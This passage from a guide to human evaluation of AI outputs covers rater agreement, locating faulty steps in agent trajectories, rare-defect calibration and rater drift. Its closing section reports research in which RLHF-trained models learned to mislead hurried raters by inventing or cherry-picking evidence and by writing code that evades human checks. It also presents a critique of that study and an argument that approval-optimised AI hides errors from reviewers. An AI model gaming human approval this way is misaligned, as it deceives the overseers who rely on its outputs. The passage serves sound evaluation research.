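- Others ask for a pattern that instructions can define well, such as what a photograph shows. Some cases will still be ambiguous.
- In others, people have to draw on their own experience and beliefs, as when they decide whether a remark is sexist. Disagreement may then show how opinion in the population divides.

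Pushing for agreement on the last kind can produce a precise but useless scale. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers who sorted television programmes into categories of violence and focused on getting the coders to agree. The coders applied the rules consistently, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have accepted.

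Rating a reply about a business plan can involve all three kinds of judgement. A box that costs $12 and sells for $9 loses money, and a rater who gets this arithmetic wrong needs correcting. Raters may interpret "the margin on each box looks tight" differently, but a written standard can settle most disagreements about whether it conveys that loss. People from different countries or professions may reasonably disagree about whether a compliment is excessive, because the answer depends partly on what they are used to.

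Calling disagreement informative can also become an excuse for vague instructions. Having raters grade the same replies again helps separate noise from lasting differences in standards or values. If raters change their own answers, the disagreement is mostly noise. If each rater gives the same answer again, the difference is a lasting one, and the leader can ask for reasons and check whether the split follows the raters' backgrounds. Even a lasting difference may come from misreading the definition, so it doesn't prove that both answers are reasonable.

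Some replies may have no single correct level. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that raters often have to choose one rating even when they consider several reasonable, and developers then combine those choices into one label. A rater who hesitates between levels 1 and 2 may record the same rating as one who is certain of level 2. The developer could instead let raters mark every level they would accept. Two raters who mark "1 or 2" and "2 or 3" disagree less than two who mark only 1 and only 3.

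A release decision still needs a single pass or fail, even when raters split. Majority voting provides one but doesn't show whether the vote was five to nothing or three to two, so it is better to keep the individual judgements alongside the decision. When raters grade how much a reply understates a fatal flaw in a plan, consensus is a sensible aim, because the flaw is a fact about the plan and the scale concerns only how plainly the reply conveys it. If trained raters keep splitting over one reply, the developer should remove it from the qualifying test, where it would penalise raters for a reasonable reading, and ask people like the intended users what they understood from it.

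## Finding the first faulty step in a long output

When an output is a twelve-reply conversation or the record of an AI agent's 150 actions, developers usually want to know whether it went wrong and where. Raters agree much less on where, partly because "where it went wrong" can mean several things.

### Three steps that could be first

Suppose a user asks an agent to work out whether the meal boxes make money, and to order packaging only if they do. A box sells for $9, costs $8 to make and $4 to deliver. The agent's trajectory, the series of steps it takes, is as follows. (The trajectory and all figures for it are invented.)

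| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens the plan and the supplier's quote. |
| 2 | It notes the price of a box as $19. |
| 3 | It rereads the plan and corrects the price to $9. |
| 4 | It assumes that the supplier's $8 includes delivery. |
| 5 | It calculates a profit of $1 a box. |
| 6 | A second agent, whose job is to check the sums, approves them without opening the quote. |
| 7 | The first agent orders 5,000 printed boxes, which the user can't return. |
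| 8 | A courier's invoice arrives, charging $4 a box. |

The agent makes its first mistake at step 2 but repairs it. It makes the mistake that decides the outcome at step 4, and the first visible sign of trouble appears at step 8. A rater told only to mark "the first error" could defend any of the three. Telling the rater which defect to look for narrows the choice. A rater looking for a wrong figure would mark step 2, while one looking for a losing plan treated as profitable can ignore the price that the agent corrected.

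Real trajectories contain many mistakes that don't matter. For a pilot study in *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three students mark every error in 50 failed trajectories. The students found 381, or nearly eight per trajectory. Earlier annotators had blamed each failure on one of these errors. Of the other 331, the agent later repaired 62%, and 31% persisted to the end. The remaining 7% were never repaired but had no effect. In one case, the agent counted four search results as two, but nothing depended on the number.

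A decisive error can occur many steps before its first visible sign. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. The median step was about 7 for the error that determined the failure, 12 for the point after which the agent never recovered, and 16 for the first observable sign. The median run lasted 27 steps. In one run, a command at step 2 failed to move the agent into the right folder but produced no error message. The agent built a whole website in the wrong place, and the first error message about it appeared at step 23.

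The annotators in that study agreed closely, with kappas from 0.78 to 0.94 for the main labels. But both had reviewed the same draft by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, so they may have agreed partly because they accepted the same suggestions. The study therefore supports the claim that the three steps can be far apart more strongly than the claim that people can find them independently.

### Finding where machine text begins

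An older experiment removed the ambiguity by using passages with a known boundary between human and machine text. Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues built an online game, described in *RoFT* (2020) and studied at larger scale in *Real or Fake Text?* (2022). Players read a passage one sentence at a time. A person had written the opening, a language model usually took over at some point, and players had to stop at the first machine-written sentence. They earned five points for an exact answer, one point less for each sentence they were late, and nothing for guessing too early.

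In the 2020 trial, players found the exact sentence about 16% of the time, and on average they guessed about two sentences late. In the 2022 study, which collected more than 21,000 judgements, they were exactly right about 23% of the time, compared with 10% for blind guessing. Players differed widely in skill, and they improved with practice when given suitable incentives.

The language models in the game are long out of date, so these rates are of historical interest. The scoring rule is still instructive because it encouraged players to answer late. Players lost at most one point by waiting for another sentence, but lost all five by stopping too early. A developer who scores raters on how well they locate the first error should decide whether early and late answers are equally bad, since raters will adjust how readily they flag an error to suit the scoring.

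### How well people agree about agents' errors

For Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, 22 computer science students labelled failed trajectories from five sources, including coding, travel planning and web tasks. The trajectories in the finished benchmark average 156 steps. Students had to mark the earliest step that introduced an error which mattered to the failure and which the agent never repaired. In the packaging example, that is step 4. Some trajectories had more than one annotator, which gave 310 pairs of labels to compare:

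| Distance between the two marked steps | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same step | 40.3% |
| 1 to 5 steps | 10.0% |
| 6 to 20 steps | 11.6% |
| More than 20 steps | 38.1% |

Most pairs of answers either matched exactly or were far apart. Accepting any answer within five steps raises agreement to 50.3%, which resolves only about a sixth of the disagreements. The students who disagreed had probably blamed different errors, and a wider tolerance would hide that without identifying the error responsible.

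These figures describe the labels before two experts settled the disagreements. The students had practised on 100 trajectories and knew that every run had failed. Only 294 of the 1,041 trajectories in the main round had more than one label. If those were harder than the rest, the figures understate how well people agree in general.

Other benchmarks report higher agreement. Qi and colleagues had three annotators label each of 400 customer-service trajectories, averaging 29 steps, and 86 coding trajectories, averaging 120 steps. Agreement on the faulty step, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.91 for customer service and 0.67 for coding. The researchers used a label only if at least two annotators agreed on it, which left about 2% of the customer-service trajectories and 8% of the coding ones without a usable label.

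Removing disputed cases before calculating kappa would make agreement look better, but it can't explain much of the difference here. Chance agreement is low because there are so many steps to choose from, so kappa is close to the share of rater pairs that marked the same step. Even if the published figures leave out every trajectory without a majority, including them would lower the kappas only to about 0.89 and 0.61, still well above the 40% exact agreement in LongRCA Bench.

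Length probably explains part of the gap between customer service and coding. It explains less of the gap between the two sets of long trajectories, which average 120 and 156 steps. Differences in tasks, annotators and detailed instructions may matter as much as length.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, labelled 220 failures, most of them in systems where several AI agents work together. Agreement between labellers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.64 for the faulty step and 0.72 for the component responsible. They calculated both figures from the first round of independent labels, before experts jointly reviewed the uncertain cases, so that review did not inflate them. Alpha can count near misses as partial agreement, so 0.64 isn't directly comparable with a share of exact matches.

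They also define the first faulty step differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later component was responsible for catching an error, they blame the step where it failed to do so. In the packaging example, that moves the label from step 4 to step 6, where the second agent approves the sums. Two careful raters could disagree by two steps only because they had learned different definitions.

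Raters also need to see what the agent saw. In an older benchmark that recorded only agents' outputs, Chen and colleagues judged that developers couldn't reliably locate the failure in at least 21% of the 184 cases. When they gave an AI system complete records of their own trajectories, it found the labelled step 30% of the time, and 17% of the time when the agents' inputs and the system descriptions were missing. In the packaging example, a rater needs to open the supplier's quote to tell that step 4 is wrong.

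### Asking whether instead of where

Even in a short output, it can be difficult to mark where a failure occurs. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) had people assess instructions that language models had written for everyday tasks, such as cooking a dish or selling a share in a flat. The instructions were based on web pages with 5 to 15 steps. Annotators looked for critical failures, meaning omissions, contradictions or other faults serious enough to prevent the reader from reaching the goal or to make the instructions unusable.

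In early pilots, which collected 300 annotations, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.273. Many annotators either treated every difference from the web page as critical or overlooked indisputable failures because the text read smoothly. The researchers revised the training several times and added examples near the boundary between harmless differences and critical failures. The final version began with a definition, then showed annotators five critical failures and six acceptable variations. Annotators had to confirm that they had read each example, and they couldn't submit an answer within the first 90 seconds.

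Chang and colleagues also gave a short qualification test, and the three people who best understood the task labelled 200 sets of instructions. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.593 on whether there was any critical failure but 0.307 on where the first one occurred, so the researchers used the yes-or-no judgement for their evaluation.

The rise in alpha from 0.273 to 0.593 may be partly due to selection rather than the new examples, because the final annotators had passed a test as well as receiving better training. The paper also doesn't specify whether the pilot figure of 0.273 refers to the yes-or-no judgement or to something else. If it refers to the location, it should be compared with 0.307, and agreement barely improved.

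The difference between 0.593 and 0.307 is more informative, because the same three people judged the same instructions both times. Some of the examples suggest why location is harder. In one, a model explains how to sell a share in a jointly owned flat but leaves out the 30-day period in which the co-owners may buy it first. Raters can agree that this is a critical failure but still mark different steps. One might mark the notice to the co-owners, because the wait should follow it, and another might mark the signing of the transfer, because it must come after the wait.

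When two steps contradict each other, it is also unclear which one is the first faulty step. In one set of instructions, the reader cuts a board into five equal pieces, then stacks them with the largest on top. Neither step is wrong by itself. Without a rule for such cases, raters who fully understand the failure may still disagree on its location.

### Rerunning the agent from each step

The agreement figures for agents' errors and how-to instructions compare one person's judgement with another's. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, provide a measurement that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the trajectory. They restart the agent from successive points in a failed run, many times each, and record how often it succeeds:

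V(hₜ) = Pr[success | hₜ, remaining steps]

The loss at step t is V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ), where hₜ is everything that has happened up to and including step t, and V(hₜ) is the agent's chance of success if it continues from there. On a failed run, the losses add up to the chance of success at the start.

Suppose the agent in the packaging example would complete its task correctly in 70% of runs from the beginning. The chance is still 70% after the agent misreads the price and corrects the error. It falls to 25% when the agent assumes that delivery is included (step 4), to 5% when the second agent approves the sums (step 6), and to 0 when the order goes out (step 7). Step 4 accounts for 45 of the 70 points lost, or 64%, while step 6 accounts for 29% and step 7 for 7%. By this measure, the delivery assumption mattered most, and the missed check was also partly to blame.

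The method worked as follows:

1. The researchers gave an AI agent 150 software repair tasks, eight times each. They selected failed runs from the 21 tasks on which it had succeeded between two and six times, because a task that always fails has no chance of success to lose.
2. They rebuilt the computer's state by repeating the agent's recorded commands and checking the results against the original run. This worked for 74% of the trajectories they tried.
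3. They restarted the agent eight times from every fifth step up to step 50 and every tenth step after that. Where the success rate fell sharply between two points, they tested the steps in between.
4. They ran further restarts around the largest drop, around steps that AI judges had labelled as the first mistake, and around the point of no return. They defined this as the earliest step after which they could be confident that the chance of success stayed below 15%.

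In all, they measured 47 failed runs, with an average of 331 restarts for each.

In one run, the agent's success rate fell from 9 out of 32 to 0 out of 32 at step 6. The action itself was a harmless file search, but with it the agent turned to the wrong part of the program. A human labeller marked step 20 and the AI judges marked steps 17 and 49, when the agent already had almost no chance of success.

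This pattern was common. Four AI judges read all 47 trajectories and supplied 162 labels. Only 7 were in the interval where the measured chance of success dropped most, and at 107 it did not drop. The human annotator, who had a background in software engineering and didn't know which runs had failed, labelled 30 of the failed runs and found a mistake in 23. Of those 23 labels, 2 were in the interval with the largest drop, 3 came before it and 18 came after it, including 10 after the point of no return. The researchers could test 10 of the human labels, and the measured chance of success did not drop at 5 of them.

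The annotator marked a mistake in one of the ten successful runs mixed in with the failures, while two of the AI judges each marked a mistake in eight. Some of those mistakes may have been real, since Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs in their study had recovered from at least one error. But the instructions asked for errors that contributed to a wrong outcome, and these runs had succeeded.

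### What the measurement misses

The labels may still have been useful despite Shen and colleagues' results. Only one person labeled the steps, so nobody knows whether others would have chosen the same ones. The instructions also asked for a step that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. A reasonable search that happens to mislead the agent can cause the largest drop without being a mistake under those instructions.

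The measurements are also noisy. Most comparisons at a labelled step used 16 restarts on each side of the step. If the true success rate is near 50%, the difference has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, so a small drop could easily be missed. And if the success rate was already close to zero before the labelled step, it can hardly drop any further.

Many failures also had no single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single drop accounted for half the total loss. When the researchers repeatedly simulated their procedure, it found the step with the largest drop only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. They consider the point of no return more dependable than the exact step. Both depend on the agent and on how many steps it has left, and a stronger agent might recover where this one could not.

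For safety work, the larger limitation is that V measures only task success. An agent might repair a program correctly but copy a customer's private data to a public website while doing so. All the tests would still pass, and V would not drop at the step where the harm occurred. V also would not drop at flattery that doesn't change the final answer. To find where such a failure begins, developers would have to redefine success as the run ending without that harm, and they would need a reliable way to detect the harm at the end of every restart.

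Restarting a conversation from different points may help locate the first faulty reply in some conversations. In the earlier example of a twelve-reply argument about the business plan, the model drops an objection in its fourth reply. A developer could restart the conversation after each reply, with another model playing the user, and have raters judge whether the final reply states the fatal flaw plainly. Suppose, with invented figures, that it does in 80% of restarts from just before the fourth reply and 30% of those from just after it. The failure probably began with that reply. Raters would only have to judge the final reply of each restart, but the result would depend on how realistically the other model played the user.

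### Labelling rules

The right step to mark depends on what the developer will do with the answer. For the packaging example, the choices are:

| Purpose | Step to mark | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Train raters to notice a defect | The first step where the defect is present, even if the agent repairs it later | 2, if the defect is a wrong figure |
| Decide what to fix in the agent | The earliest error that mattered and that the agent never repaired | 4 |
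| Decide where someone should have stepped in | The last step before the harm became irreversible | 6 |
| Measure how long failures stay hidden | The first visible sign, together with the error behind it | 8 and 4 |

The instructions should tell raters which definition of "the first error" to use and include a worked example in which the definitions give different answers. If the developer needs answers under more than one definition, a separate question for each is better than a single question about "the first error". Raters can also record whether the agent repaired each mistake, so the developer can change the definition later without having every output reread.

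The instructions should include a rule for cases where the choice of which step to mark is a matter of convention. For an omission, raters could mark the first step that should not have happened without the missing one, such as signing the transfer before the 30 days were over. If two steps contradict each other, they could mark the later one unless the earlier one is wrong on its own. When one agent instructs another, Zhang and colleagues mark the instruction if it contains the error, and the second agent's step only if the error first arises there.

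Developers should choose the tolerance for counting two answers as agreement before they see the labels, and should take the output's length into account. Two people picking steps at random would land within five steps of each other about 48% of the time in a 20-step output, but only 7% of the time in a 150-step output. Developers should report exact agreement, agreement within the tolerance and the share of pairs that are far apart. When many pairs are far apart, the raters need a clearer rule about which error counts. When a failure builds up gradually, raters could mark an interval instead of a single step.

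Raters should first decide whether an output contains a failure, and try to locate it only if they think it does. Some of the outputs should be faultless. Raters shouldn't know how a run ended unless they need this to judge it, because people who know that a run failed will expect to find a mistake.

Many uses require only a yes-or-no answer about whether an output is faulty. A developer can estimate how often a model fails, or whether a new version fails more often than the last, without knowing which step went wrong. The yes-or-no answer is also safer if raters in a pilot agree that outputs are faulty but still choose steps far apart after discussing the rule. Their explanations may still help a developer find the cause, but reporting a single step chosen by majority vote would suggest more precision than the raters achieved.

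## Keeping raters calibrated when failures are rare

Raters who qualify then read ordinary outputs, nearly all of which are faultless. Suppose a model writes 10,000 replies to business plans, and 50 of them have a level 3 defect. (The figures for business plans in this section are invented.) A rater with a hit rate of 65% and a false-alarm rate of 10% finds about 33 of the 50 and raises 995 false alarms, so about 3% of the flags are correct. A rater who just meets the qualifying standard, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 15%, finds 40 and raises about 1,490 false alarms, so again only about 3% of the flags are correct. For half of the first rater's flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.3%.

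A second rater can check the flags. If this rater has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the first and errs independently, they will confirm about 21 of the 33 real defects and 100 of the false alarms, so about one confirmed flag in six is a real defect. But the two raters have confirmed only about 21 of the 50 defects. The first rater missed about 17, which are scattered among nearly 9,000 unflagged replies, so a random sample of 500 of those replies would contain about one.

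### Why people flag less when defects are rare

The calculation assumes that a rater's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same at work, but they probably won't. When defects are rare, people flag less readily and miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in baggage screening and medical image reading.

Flagging less is partly a sensible response. If p is the base rate, the criterion that minimises the total cost of errors is:

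c = ln[(1 − p)/p × cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss] / d′

If both errors are equally bad and the base rate is 0.5%, the fraction inside the logarithm is 199. For the rater in the example, whose sensitivity (d′) is 1.67, the best criterion is ln(199)/1.67 = 3.17. At that criterion the rater would catch about 1% of level 3 defects and be right 99.5% of the time, the same accuracy as someone who passed every reply without reading it.

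Paying raters for overall accuracy therefore encourages them to miss rare defects. If a miss is 199 times as serious as a false alarm, the best criterion is 0, where this rater catches about 80% of the defects and flags about 20% of the faultless replies. Raters can't work out the right balance unless someone tells them how serious each kind of error is.

### An experiment with rare blood cells

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, first reanalysed two laboratory experiments in which students judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed cancerous cells called blasts. The students knew the share of blasts in advance. The rarer the blasts were, the larger the share of them the students missed. When 10% of the pictures showed blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of the blasts.

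Majority voting can increase the share of defects that are missed. If raters err independently and each catches a defect with probability p, a majority of three catches it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is less than p when p is below one half. With p at 40%, a majority of three catches 35% of the defects and a majority of seven catches 29%. A developer could instead investigate any reply that at least one of three raters flags. That would catch 78% of the defects, but if each rater has a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would also flag 14% of the faultless replies.

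The field experiment took place on DiagnosUs, a platform where users label medical images in contests for small prizes. Of the images each of the 290 participants saw, two thirds had no known answer as far as the platform's users could tell, and participants received no feedback on them. One in five of these unlabelled images showed a blast. The other third were test images, which gave feedback after each answer and determined the prizes. Epping and colleagues varied two things:

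- The share of blasts among the feedback images was either 20%, matching the unlabelled images, or 50%.
- Participants either answered yes or no, or used a slider to give the probability that the image showed a blast.

When 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. When 50% did, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, so the two kinds of error were more evenly balanced. The feedback images were a third of the images participants saw, so the change also raised the overall share of blasts from 20% to 30%. The experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of seeing more blasts.

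The researchers also tried to correct the probabilities afterwards with this formula:

ln[f(p)/(1 − f(p))] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

Here p is the probability someone gave and f(p) is the corrected one. A positive β raises every probability, and α makes the probabilities more or less extreme. The feedback images have known answers, so they can be used to estimate α and β. For example, when nine people's individually corrected probabilities averaged between 29% and 43%, about 75% of the images showed blasts. With α at 1, a β of about 1.7 would turn an average of 36% into 75%.

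These are the results when 20% of the feedback images showed blasts:

| Labels | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, corrected individually | about 60% | about 3% |
| Nine people, yes or no | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine people, corrected individually | about 55% | under 3% |
| Nine people, corrected individually and then as a group | about 9% | about 3% |

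Correcting each person separately increased the misses, probably because someone who is often wrong about a rare event should seldom give it a probability above 50%, however suspicious the image looks. When nine such people all lean towards "blast", their agreement is stronger evidence than any one person's probability, and the group correction accounts for this. The experiment did not test the group correction alone, so it doesn't show whether the individual correction helped.

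Image classifiers trained on these labels reproduced most of the errors. Those trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24% of the blasts, compared with 28% for the labels themselves. A developer who trains an AI judge on raters' labels can expect it to learn some of the raters' reluctance to flag failures.

The evidence comes from one image task, and a base rate of 20% is 40 times the one in the business-plan example. The prizes also rewarded accuracy, which encourages people to pass doubtful images when blasts are rare. The effect probably runs in the same direction for written replies, but with different error rates.

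### From a series full of defects to a stream with few

Half of the replies in the business-plan training and the qualifying test are faulty, so raters may start work expecting many defects and flag too much. They may then flag less and less as they find that almost every reply is sound. After a month of work, a rater's hit rate is likely to be lower than it was on the qualifying test.

Raters still need to see many defects in training to learn what they look like. Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of items with known answers. One gives raters feedback and can contain many defects to counteract the prevalence effect. The other measures their performance and has the same base rate of defects as ordinary work.

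At a base rate of 0.5%, the second recommendation is impractical, because a measuring set with 40 faulty replies would need 8,000 replies. A developer can instead estimate the false-alarm rate and the hit rate separately. Almost every ordinary reply is faultless, so the share of ordinary replies that a rater flags is close to the false-alarm rate. To estimate the hit rate, the developer has to slip faulty replies into the rater's work.

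Raters could spend half an hour a week practicing with feedback on new replies from the graded series, half of them faulty. It is unknown whether so little practice would hold the criterion steady, since feedback images made up a third of the work on DiagnosUs.

The developer can also raise the base rate by filtering the replies automatically before raters read them. Suppose the filter selects 1,000 of the 10,000 replies, including 45 of the 50 faulty ones. A rater with the original rates would find about 29 defects and raise about 96 false alarms, so 23% of the flags would be right, up from 3%, and the rater would read only a tenth as many replies. But raters would not see the defects that the filter missed. These may all be of one kind, such as sober replies that never mention the loss, so raters should also read a random sample of the replies that the filter did not select.

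### Hidden test items and a rule for retraining

A hidden test item is a reply with an agreed severity level that looks like any other reply in the rater's work. Suppose a rater judges 60 replies a day, including two faulty hidden items and one faultless one. After four five-day weeks, the rater has judged 40 faulty hidden items, which is enough to notice a large drop in the hit rate, the share of faulty items the rater catches. One week's ten are too few, because a rater who catches eight of them could have a true hit rate anywhere from 49% to 94%.

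The developer should decide in advance what result will send a rater back for training. One possible trigger is catching 26 or fewer of the last 40 faulty items at level 3. A rater whose true hit rate is still 80% would meet it by chance about 2% of the time, and one whose hit rate has fallen to 60% would meet it about 79% of the time. With 20 raters and a check every four weeks, the rule would retrain somebody unnecessarily about once every ten weeks. A second trigger could be a sharp change in how often the rater flags ordinary replies, which can be detected much sooner because raters see so many ordinary replies. The developer then has to find out whether the change came from the model or the rater.

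*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) suggests flagging the most extreme raters, those below the 2.5th or above the 97.5th percentile on measures such as strictness. This suits a large pool in which most raters are reliable. But it always flags someone, even when everyone is well calibrated, and it flags no more raters when the whole pool has drifted. Comparing each rater with a fixed standard avoids both problems.

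Hidden items work only while raters can't recognise them. Their replies should come from the same model and be in the same format as the rest of the day's work, and no two hidden items should use the same plan. Raters shouldn't get feedback on individual hidden items, since that would reveal which ones they were. Telling raters that hidden items exist is fair and may help keep them alert, but it could also make them flag more.

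### Telling a stricter rater from a worse model

Developers often track a model's average score over months while raters come and go, so a change in raters can look like a change in the model. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) is a preliminary study of an AI agent that conducts live job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers watched 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026 and scored each on nine aspects, such as pauses, audio quality and conversation structure. Differences between the 14 batches of recordings explained 1.4% of the variation in the combined score, while batch and reviewer identity together explained 16.2%.

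Reviewer A scored part of every batch. Reviewer B joined in May and scored about half of each later batch. On the same batches, B's combined scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's, so the raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month over the six months. After adjustment for the reviewers, it rose by 0.102 a month. A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, rose by a similar 0.124. The agent had apparently been improving, but B's stricter scoring hid it.

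A single correction for B's strictness would not have been enough, because it varied with the type of question. It was greatest where reviewers judged a degree and close to zero where they recorded an event. B scored the agent 1.40 standard deviations lower than A on pauses, where reviewers have to decide how long is too long, but the two agreed closely on whether the video froze. Although stricter on the graded questions, B was more lenient about critical failures, flagging fewer than A (2.0% against 5.0%).

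For the business plans, the developer can ask raters to judge how plainly a reply conveys the loss and also to record whether it mentions price at all. The second is a yes-or-no question, so the answer should hardly depend on who gives it. If the share of replies that mention price stays the same while the average severity rating rises, a change in the raters is a likely explanation.

Adjusting for raters' strictness can change which model looks best. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed ratings that OpenAI had collected for news summaries from 19 sources, which were mostly language models but also included human writers and a method that copied an article's first three sentences. Fifteen raters had scored the summaries for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. By raw averages, the best language model was T5, which ranked between the human writers and the copied sentences.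 After they adjusted the scores with a many-facet Rasch model, two models trained on human feedback outranked every other source, including the human writers. One of the two had received many of its scores from a strict rater who mostly kept to the middle of the scale.

These new rankings are less certain than they look. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate equation for each source because they could not estimate a version that included the source as a factor. It is unclear, then, whether adjusted scores for different sources are on the same scale. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

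Adjusting for differences in rater strictness requires raters to score some of the same replies. Suppose raters A and B both score a shared sample every month. In January, A's average severity level is 1.0 and B's is 1.6, so B is stricter by 0.6. If A does 80% of the remaining work in January but only 20% in June, with B doing the rest, the model's average on that work rises from 1.12 to 1.48, although neither the model nor either rater has changed. The shared sample shows this, because both raters' averages on it are the same as in January.

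The sample can also reveal a change in a rater's strictness. If A's average on it rises to 1.4 by June while B's stays at 1.6, A has probably become stricter. Zhang and Esposito checked for this by comparing A and B in each of the nine batches the two raters shared. The gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, which is more variation than chance would explain. The adjustment is therefore good enough for following the agent over months, but not for judging a single batch.

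If both raters' averages rise by 0.4, the model may have become worse or both raters may have become stricter, and comparing their scores on the same replies can't show which happened. Raters who discuss their work every week could easily drift together. To check for this, the developer can mix some of January's replies into June's work. If those replies now get higher levels than they did in January, the raters have become stricter. Raters who didn't see the replies in January are best for this check, provided that the shared sample shows how their scores compare with the other raters'.

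Evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewers can help too. In Zhang and Esposito's study, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, which supports the improvement in the scores. But the people being interviewed also changed over those months and may have complained less for other reasons.

Raters can also change within a single session. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) extends the usual equation to allow a rater's ability to tell items apart to rise or fall over the session through learning or fatigue, and a judgement to depend on the item before it. Its main example is people rating smells in a recorded order. A developer can use such a model only if the rating software stores the order in which each rater saw the replies, which takes no extra effort if done from the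 start.

### Second passes

Another safeguard is to have someone review finished judgements. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators reviewed error marks in machine translations of news. The marks came from the reviewer, another translator or an automatic system, and the reviewers didn't know which. They could delete, change or add marks. Each cell in the table gives the figure for Chinese to English, then English to German, as a percentage of the number of earlier marks.

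| What the second pass did | Own marks | Another translator's | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 81%, 83% | 62%, 67% | 48%, 48% |
| Changed | 8%, 6% | 13%, 12% | 23%, 28% |
| Deleted | 11%, 10% | 25%, 21% | 29%, 25% |
| Added new marks | 30%, 41% | 59%, 55% | 174%, 202% |

On a second pass, translators found many errors they had missed the first time, even in translations they had marked themselves. Agreement between separate groups of translators also increased. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between their marks rose from 0.31 to 0.36 for Chinese to English and from 0.32 to 0.39 for English to German. Greater agreement doesn't prove that the new marks were right, but the groups had worked independently, so neither had copied the other.

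Reviewers may also trust earlier marks too much. To test this, Riley and colleagues planted false marks, labelled as major errors, on words that no translator had criticised. The median reviewer left 9% of them unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 14% in English-to-German, but one reviewer left 79%, which an average across reviewers would have hidden. Any developer who relies on second passes should test each reviewer with planted marks, which are a form of hidden test item.

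The experiment used texts with many errors. When only one reply in 200 is faulty, reviewing every reply twice doubles the work and catches few additional failures. It makes more sense to review all flagged replies and a random sample of those that raters passed. The reviewer shouldn't see the first verdict on the sampled replies, because knowing that a rater has already passed a reply gives the reviewer even less reason to expect a defect.

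### The objection that raters learn yesterday's failures

All these checks use known failures. But developers often train models on human judgements, and a model trained this way may stop making the errors that raters catch while still making those they miss. The checks would then improve raters' ability to find errors that the model no longer makes.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people are likely to approve, usually with a second model (the reward model) that predicts their approval. The researchers trained small models, now long out of date, to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

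After the models were trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. In one version of the story task, people accepted 41% of the wrong answers before the training and 65% after it. The models had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the story. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the common errors people check for, but still failed on harder cases.

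A later test casts doubt on how far this reflects ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code. The code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story, so it could not score answers for correctness. With both flaws, the model could not learn to answer correctly.

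Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but it still did not gain reward while losing accuracy. The newer model or the smaller changes therefore account for part of the difference between the original experiment and the repeat.

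They did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model. They don't dispute the general risk, and they note that training on users' feedback has already led models to mislead people in real products. The 2024 result is still good evidence that people in a hurry accept well-argued wrong answers, but it is weak evidence that competent training on raters' judgements makes models produce more of them.

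*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that optimising AI-written research for human approval concentrates its errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. For example, suppose a model makes 100 obvious errors and 100 well-hidden ones, and raters catch 90 of the obvious ones and 20 of the hidden ones, or 55% in all. If training removes the errors they caught, 10 obvious and 80 hidden errors remain. Raters with the same skill would then catch about 9 of the obvious errors and 16 of the hidden ones, or 28% in all.

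Hidden test items made from old failures would not reveal this, because raters' scores on them would stay the same. A drop in flags would look like the model had improved, which would be partly true, since the model makes fewer errors than before.

Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes that no person would. For example, an AI agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for. A reviewer used to human errors may not think to check file names. They consider selecting and training judges likely to be insufficient, because human judgement itself is limited. They are concerned with research whose conclusions can't be checked directly. Their objection is weaker for the business plans, where anyone can tell that the plan loses money by comparing the price with the cost. It is strongest for failures that even experts with unlimited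 time could not identify.

### Fresh examples and help from AI

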